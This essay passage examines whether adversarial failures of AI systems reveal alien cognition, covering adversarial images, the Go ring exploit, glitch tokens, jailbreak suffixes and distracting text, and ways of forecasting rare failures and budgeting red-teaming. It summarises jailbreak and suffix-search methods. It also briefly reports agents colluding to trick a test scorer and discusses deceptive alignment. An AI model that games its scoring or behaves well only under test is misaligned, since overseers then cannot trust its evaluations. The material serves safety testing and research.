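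Guessing a label is also much easier than inventing the image. These results suggest that people could help interpret strange failures once a search has found them, but they don't show that people would have found the failures on their own.

### Pictures that sway people too

Elsayed and colleagues gave several networks a limit of human vision by adding a layer in front that blurs images roughly as the eye does. They searched for small image changes that would fool ten networks at once. Between 57% and 89% of the time, the altered images also fooled two networks that weren't used in the search.

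The researchers then showed pictures to 38 people for 63 to 71 milliseconds each and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". Brief viewing makes people less accurate, so even a weak influence can show up. To check that the changes didn't simply make the pictures harder to see, the researchers added the same changes upside down to other copies, which hardly ever fooled the networks. In another test, neither label was right. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered to make the networks label it a dog, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the label that the change favoured more often than they would have by chance.

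*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers, gives the size of the effect. People made more errors on the altered pictures than on the upside-down controls, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. The standardized difference, Cohen's *d*, was 0.66, a medium effect by convention. This probably isn't independent confirmation, since the number of participants in every group matches the 2018 experiment.

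Their other experiments are new and had no time limit. Nearly 1,200 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different small change, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example, even if the photograph showed something else. No pixel changed by more than 16 steps on a scale of 255. Across the three experiments, people's choices matched the networks' classifications roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and larger changes had larger effects.

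So the changes that fool networks also affect people. But they can completely reverse a network's answer, whereas they shifted people's choices by only a few percentage points, even in experiments designed to reveal a weak influence. Veerabadran and colleagues describe this as a difference in how networks and people balance a picture's main content against a weaker signal on top of it. That difference could still be alien by the definition above if it persisted under fair conditions, but it is smaller than it first appears from the failures.

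The researchers could also attack networks more directly than people. They could follow a network's gradient, but nobody can compute the gradient of a brain, so they attacked people with pictures built to fool networks. The failure of such a picture to fool people does not show that they are robust, just as the KataGo adversary's poor results against Leela Zero did not show that Leela Zero judged rings correctly. Elsayed and colleagues similarly note that people who have time to look may be more robust, or may be vulnerable to changes that no search on a network would find.

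### What a repeatable error can reveal

The second premise is fairly well supported. KataGo repeatedly lost to the ring exploit, the best suffixes worked on many different requests, and glitch tokens cause errors under several prompts. The third premise is weaker, because an error can recur for reasons that have little to do with representation.

Firestone gives an example from image recognition. People can recognize an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but if the patch gets slightly smaller, most of them suddenly can't. Networks tested on the same patches got worse gradually. The researchers concluded that people recognize objects from indivisible pieces and networks don't. But they had chosen the patches using people's responses, and when another team chose patches using the networks' responses, the networks showed the same sudden drop. The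 networks did rely on different parts of the picture, but there was now little support for the claim that they used a fundamentally different process.

Another apparent difference between neural networks and people disappeared with training. Many networks label a picture of a cat with elephant skin "elephant" because they rely on texture more than shape. When researchers trained networks on pictures in which texture gave no clue to the right label, the networks began to label such pictures "cat". Networks could use shape all along, but their usual training did little to encourage it.

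Firestone also describes a difference between people and machines that poor eyesight or a missing label can't explain. In 2018, researchers trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all of them did little better than chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Even ducklings can learn similar tasks. This is the kind of evidence that an argument for alien cognition needs, though it doesn't show how the models of 2026 would perform.

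Buckner (2020) argues in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* that a systematic error can also be an artefact, a regular pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to change pitch even though the horn itself doesn't change. Someone unaware of this Doppler effect will draw the wrong conclusion, while a weather forecaster can use it to measure how fast something is approaching.

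Ilyas and colleagues showed that patterns invisible to people can be useful to a network. Buckner says these may be artefacts of how networks process images, or real patterns that we can't perceive. Many birds have four types of colour receptor, where most people have three. A patch of plumage that looks dull to us may look vivid to another bird, and we would be wrong to call the bird mistaken. If networks also detect real patterns that we can't, some of what we call their errors are due to the limits of our own perception.

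To tell the two apart, Buckner suggests applying many different learning methods to the same data. A pattern that turns up with most of them is less likely to be an artefact of any single method. This only works if the methods really differ. Ten image networks with the same basic design and training set can all label an image "volcano" because of a shared artefact.

### Strings that carry meaning for a model

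Similar questions arise about text. *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025) reports a search for strings that look like gibberish to people but work as ordinary instructions for a language model. The researchers took LIMA, a small, high-quality set of instructions and answers, and replaced the instructions with such strings. They trained three models on this version and compared them with the same models trained on the original.

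| Model | Win rate against the version trained on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.13% |
| Llama 3 70B | 52.22% |

A rate of 50% would mean the two versions were equally good, so training on the strange instructions did little harm. The researchers think models filter out the irrelevant tokens in such a string and infer the meaning of the rest from context. People do something similar when they read a telegram or a garbled text message, although they couldn't read these strings.

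The models could also have reached near-equal results by learning mostly from the answers and ignoring the instructions. Training another copy with random strings in place of the instructions would show how much the instructions contribute. If the instructions carry meaning for the model, it has connected an unfamiliar form to a familiar request. It would then read text differently from us, but the meaning it finds there would be ordinary.

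### A Go master who forgets every game

Suppose a Go master forgets each game as soon as it ends and begins the next one rested and exactly as skilled as before. Her opponent is a program that can play millions of games against her and that learns from the results, as the adversary trained against KataGo did. At an hour per game, a million games would take 114 years without a break, so nobody could try this with a real person.

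Suppose there is a kind of position that she misjudges 80% of the time, but that arises in only one of every 100,000 ordinary games. Over a career of 10,000 games, she has about a 10% chance of ever meeting it. In a million such games the program would meet it ten times on average, and the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − 0.000008)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%.

The program could then learn to steer her into that position every time, and she would never remember having been there.

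There are reasons to think such positions exist. Veerabadran and colleagues cite a theoretical argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier with many input dimensions, human or machine, will have adversarial examples if it handles noise or natural variation imperfectly. They also describe an experiment that came closer to attacking a brain directly, in which Yuan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to imitate the responses of face-selective neurons in macaque monkeys, then used it to alter pictures. The alterations were easy to see, but they influenced both monkeys and people in the predicted direction.

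The master, however, can check a group of any shape by counting its liberties one by one, and she can count again when a large group seems to be running short. The program would probably find a way to beat her repeatedly, but it is less likely to find one as simple as the ring, which strong players see coming. An exploit against her would more likely rely on a danger hidden in a long, complicated fight.

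Even if a program beat a player every time, that record might reveal little about how she sees the board. If she always chose the same move in the same position, the program could win once because of an ordinary mistake and then replay that game forever. Much of what looks inhuman about losing the same way a thousand times therefore comes from not remembering the earlier games.

KataGo also carries nothing over from one game to the next, because its weights don't change. A person who remembered losing to the ring a few times would change her play. This difference matters in practice, but it concerns learning rather than representation. A fair comparison would match the frozen program with a master who forgets each game, or a retrained program with a player who has had some lessons. KataGo does badly in the second comparison too, since a version of it was still vulnerable to new rings after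 nine rounds of retraining, while people can teach a novice to avoid them.

Chatbots also usually have no memory of earlier conversations, so someone who gets a refusal can start a new one and try again hundreds of times. A human clerk would soon become suspicious. An attack that succeeds on the 500th attempt may work more because of this lack of memory than because of anything peculiar in how the model reads.

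### Four tests

Lack of experience may be enough to explain an error on an input far outside normal use. If a person with matched exposure would also fail, we need not suppose that the system has an alien representation. An error is harder to attribute to unfamiliarity if it persists after training on examples, or if it recurs across systems with different designs and training data.

| Test | Glitch tokens | Ring exploit | Gibberish suffixes |
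|---|---|---|---|
| Is the input within normal use? | Sometimes, as in product names and code | Legal, but very rare | No |
| Would a person with matched exposure fail? | Probably | Probably not | Unclear what would count as a match |
| Does the error survive training on examples? | Probably not, though the direct test is missing | Yes, in new forms | In part |
| Does it recur across systems? | The problem does, but the particular tokens vary | Yes | Sometimes |

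Glitch tokens are the best case for the unfamiliar-inputs explanation. A person asked to copy " SolidGoldMagikarp" sees a row of letters, but the model receives one token whose embedding barely changed in training. The fair human equivalent is to ask someone to spell out the sound of a single character from a script they have never learned, which they would also fail to do. The comparison in the first premise is therefore unfair, because the person and the model receive different information.

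Evidence from training also supports the unfamiliar-input explanation. Far fewer tokens failed in GPT-NeoX, whose tokenizer and model learned from the same text, than in OLMo, where the two learned from different text. But unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain why ChatGPT confidently answered "distribute", since a person who didn't know the character would normally say so. This suggests a model can be bad at recognizing its own ignorance, which is a separate fault. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain why some broader tests flag common words such as "wurden".

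The ring exploit gives the strongest case that Go programs and humans represent the board differently. Both see the same board and play by the same rules. Lack of practice can't easily explain the program's error, because rings in real danger are rare in human games too. Human players still see the capture coming, though KataGo has played far more games than any of them. The error also appeared in several convolutional programs and in a transformer.

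Firestone's approach suggests also loosening the program's limits to see whether the error goes away. A longer search corrected the transformer's misjudgement of one ring on a small board. But KataGo still chose losing moves in some positions after a billion visits, so limited search doesn't seem to be the whole problem.

There are two reasons for caution. First, Go players have a lifetime of experience with closed loops such as fences, ropes and bracelets, which Go programs lack. The gap might narrow if both had the same exposure. Second, the programs share self-play, tree search and similar input features, so they are not the independent methods that Buckner's test requires. And if David Wu is right that the network counts some liberties twice, the difference would be a narrow counting error that is quite easy to understand, rather than a sign of an incomprehensible mind.

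Researchers dispute whether **gibberish suffixes** reveal alien cognition or only unfamiliar inputs, because different tests support different explanations. The suffixes are far outside normal use, which favours unfamiliarity. But a chatbot, unlike an image classifier, can reply that a string makes no sense, so its failure can't be blamed on the lack of a suitable answer. We also don't know what experience a person would need for a fair comparison with the model. Someone who had read as much broken code and corrupted text as a language model might find meaning in strings that look like junk to most people.

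Training results don't settle the question either. In He and colleagues' film-review experiment, more than half of new suffixes still worked on Llama 3.1 after it was trained on actual suffixes, but almost none worked after it was trained on hidden-layer perturbations. Training could therefore mostly fix the weakness in that narrow task, though the more effective method did not use example suffixes. Transfer between models is also uneven, with some suffixes working on several companies' models and others failing on a larger model from the same family.

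The best explanation may differ from one suffix to another. A suffix that clumsily asks the model to begin by agreeing is partly a readable message, and a person can see why it might work. One that works by dominating the model's attention looks more like an artefact in Buckner's sense. Other suffixes would be much better evidence of an alien way of reading if models with different designs and training data all extracted a meaning from them that people can't.

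## When failures found only by search matter in use

Hardly anyone types gibberish suffixes, whether or not they show that models process text very differently from people. So a critic can accept that searches find failures people miss and still dismiss those failures as curiosities.

One reason failures found only by search may matter in use is that attackers can run searches too. Once one attacker finds a string that works, others can copy it without having the model's weights or knowing why it works. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, make the general point that very rare inputs can become much more likely when an adversary chooses them. But attackers will probably use the easiest method available, so few will bother with a gradient search while plain-language tricks still work. The concern therefore applies most to open models,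 whose weights anyone can use to run a search, and to products whose developers have already blocked the easier methods.

A system can also learn during training to exploit a weakness that nobody was looking for. If it learns by raising a score, it tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, which may include some that exploit a flaw in the scoring. The automated attacker in *The Attacker Moves Second* did this when it learned to repeat a string many times. AI systems that exchange messages might find each other's weaknesses in a similar way, though that is more speculative. Wu and Hilton also discuss deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. Some ordinary feature of real use that testers had failed to imitate could then trigger bad behaviour.

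### What 10,000 clean tests can miss

The critic also has to reckon with heavy use, which reaches inputs that no test set contains. Suppose a model fails on one query in ten million, and its developer tests 10,000 random queries. The chance that the developer sees no failure is

(1 − 0.0000001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.999.

In a billion queries, the expected number of failures is

1,000,000,000 × 0.0000001 = 100.

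The developer would need about 30 million random tests for a 95% chance of seeing the failure once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. If 10,000 random tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which could still mean up to about 300,000 failures in a billion queries.

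Whether a hundred failures matter depends on how much harm each one does. A hundred garbled product names would be a minor nuisance, but even one set of working instructions for a weapon may be unacceptable.

Heavy use makes glitch tokens and odd but readable phrases a practical concern, because users may enter them by accident. Random typing would produce a particular 20-token suffix only about once in 10⁹⁴ tries, so gibberish suffixes matter mainly because attackers can use them deliberately.

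### Forecasting from the worst test results

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to predict failures that a small test set would miss. They start from the fact that a query the model refuses every time might still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability, *p*. They can calculate it from the probabilities the model gives to a chosen harmful output, or sample many replies and count. The forecast works as follows:

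1. Measure *p* for each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to rarer queries. With *n* queries in use, the worst should be roughly a one-in-*n* case.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor, which is 0.8 in this invented example.

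| Queries | −ln *p* for the worst one | Chance that it produces the behaviour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 1 in 270,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 8 | 1 in 3,000 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 6.4 | 1 in 600 | Forecast |

The chance of at least one failure when each query gets one reply is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ),

which can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous.

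To check the method, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of several dangerous substances, and tried them on Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried.

The remaining forecasts could be badly wrong. The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, so if 72% of the forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Underestimating the risk gives a developer false confidence. The method did this 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

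The largest deployment they simulated was at most a thousand times the size of the test set. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries means extrapolating by a factor of a million. They describe this as only slightly more extrapolation on their plot, which seems optimistic given how large some of their errors were.

The forecasts also assume that the queries a model gets in use resemble the test queries. If the test queries are all plain English requests, the forecasts don't cover gibberish suffixes.

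### Estimating probabilities too small to observe

Wu and Hilton studied a narrower problem, for which they could calculate nearly exact answers. They gave three small language models random inputs of eight kinds, such as computer code or Spanish words, and asked how often a particular token would be the model's top choice for the next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to find the true rates, and picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each estimation method roughly 65,000 runs, so random sampling would almost never have produced a useful estimate.

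Their more accurate methods use importance sampling, which favors inputs likely to cause the rare output and then corrects for that bias. Each sampled input that causes the output counts as *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*), where *P*(*x*) is the input's normal probability and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the biased sampling. Every other input counts as zero, and the average estimates how often the output normally occurs. Suppose only one input causes the output, and it normally appears once in a million draws, but the biased sampling draws it half the time. Each time it is drawn, it counts as 0.000001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.000002. The other half of the draws count as zero, so the average is 0.000001, which matches the output's normal probability.

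One version uses a gradient to pick replacement tokens, a method adapted from GCG. This partly answers the critic, because a search for strange failures can also estimate how rare they are, as long as someone can specify how likely each input is in use.

Another method estimates the probability of the token without finding an input that produces it. It splits the model's final activations on each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real sets of activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the token. Such methods might help with triggers like the factors of RSA-2048, which no search can find. But they assume the two parts vary independently. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same range of probabilities, warns that the estimates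 can be biased when this assumption is false.

On the largest of the three models, estimates were typically off by a factor of about 5 with the best importance sampling method, 9 with the recombined activations, and 14 with the same best guess for every token. These figures make the methods look somewhat better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true rates for other tokens, which a developer wouldn't have. The largest model had only four layers, and the researchers acknowledge that the behaviour people worry about usually involves long outputs rather than a single token.

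Another suggestion is to test on an artificial mixture of inputs broad enough to give anything that might occur in use at least a small probability. The mixture could include suffixes and glitch tokens, but the measured failure rate would no longer be the one users experience.

### Ordinary sentences that cause odd errors

Ordinary text can trigger some failures found by search, so the objection that nobody types gibberish doesn't apply to them. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) searched for irrelevant text that would lead a model to a wrong answer when added to a maths problem. Their program, CatAttack, is a version of PAIR. It first attacked a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are slow and expensive to attack.

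CatAttack misled V3 on 574 of 1,618 problems that the model had previously solved. Of these altered problems, 114 also led the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to a wrong answer. The researchers checked the results by hand and found that only about 60% of the altered problems kept their original meaning. R1's answer was wrong in about 80% of those, which leaves roughly 55 genuine failures.

They picked three additions from these that could go on any problem: a piece of advice about saving money, a fact about how much cats sleep, and a question suggesting a particular number as the answer. R1's error rate on 225 new problems was 1.5% without an addition. It was 4.5% when a problem counted as an error if any of the three additions led to a wrong answer.

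This threefold increase is less impressive than it sounds, because it pools three attempts. If R1 had an independent 1.5% chance of error on each attempt, the chance of at least one error in three would be

1 − 0.985³ ≈ 4.4%.

Taken separately, the additions multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7, 1.0 and 2.0. If these figures follow the order in which the paper introduces the additions, the cat fact had no effect on R1's error rate, although the abstract says it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer. The suggested number would then have had the largest effect, and it might sway a person too. With the additions, R1's reply was more than twice its original length in 16.2% of cases, though some of this may be normal variation between runs.

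Irrelevant text still misled many models in 2026. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), adding an irrelevant passage to a graduate economics exam reduced the share of answers with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9% across 38 models, while the explanations stayed as coherent as before. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that accuracy falls further when the irrelevant text resembles the question, which fits the weak effect of the cat fact.

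How well models resist distraction varies a good deal. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) added irrelevant rules to logic problems and found that two small open models, Phi-4-reasoning-plus and Qwen3.5-9B, still got every answer right with 128 added rules. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. These results don't show how the newest commercial models would do.

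Users found another odd failure without any search. In September 2025, a post showing that GPT-5 could not handle a question about a seahorse emoji spread widely, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*. No such emoji exists, but the model insisted that it did and struggled to produce it. Many people also believe they remember one, as the researcher Theia Vogel points out in a post quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji*, but a person would look through the keyboard and give up.

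Brian Huang, quoted in the blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, suggests that the model combines its internal representations of "seahorse" and "emoji", as it would for a real emoji, but has no matching output. Newer models may no longer say the emoji exists. In Opper's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, an undated web page with the same title, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all answered no, while GPT-5 still answered yes. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single run in which the models could read each other's arguments, and the run didn't include newer flagship models.

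Testers can also miss failures that are easy to understand. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes an investigation with the research organisation METR, which found that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July had worked together for days to trick the program that scored them. This surprised the people running the test, though they might have anticipated it by thinking about how people cheat for better scores. A developer who spent the whole budget on searching for strange strings would neglect failures of this kind.

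### Dividing a testing budget

Scanning every token in a vocabulary costs so little that it barely affects the budget. It is harder to decide how to divide the remaining money between human testers, language-model attackers and gradient searches.

Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on a simpler version of this choice, in which a red-teamer could buy many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much. Using a small sample from each model, the forecasts identified the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the option that was better in more settings. They were right 79% of the time when the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100. In one case the expensive model wrote better attacks, but buying ten times as many from the cheap model still worked better.

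They didn't include people, and they looked for the single worst query rather than a variety of failures. A developer who wants variety could use the Good–Turing estimate from statistics:

chance that the next success is a new kind of failure ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ total successes.

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Human testers | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 40 | 200 |
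| Kinds of failure seen exactly once | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that the next success is a new kind | 20% | 1% |
| Cost per success | $100 | $10 |
| Expected cost of a new kind | $500 | $1,000 |

The developer should spend the next dollar on human red-teamers, even though the program costs a tenth as much per success. If the red-teamers start to repeat themselves, the money should move to the program. The developer also has to sort the attacks by how they work, check whether the other method has already found the same kind, and give more weight to the failures that would do the most harm.

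The best way to divide a testing budget also depends on the product. The developer of an open model should spend more on gradient searches and tampering, because anyone who downloads the model can do the same. If the product is a chatbot with many users and few dangerous abilities, more of the budget should go to realistic queries and forecasts based on them. Jones and colleagues warn that a search can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, or miss failures because it explores the wrong kind of input.

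A search budget also has to include people's time, because somebody has to decide whether each reported failure is real (the test-oracle problem). In about 40% of the altered problems that fooled R1, the alteration had changed the question, and the researchers discovered this only by reading them.

Developers should also set aside some money for monitoring after release, since users will ask questions that nobody thought to test. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a query produces a given behaviour) among real queries. Developers could then spot the risk of a harmful behaviour before it first occurs.
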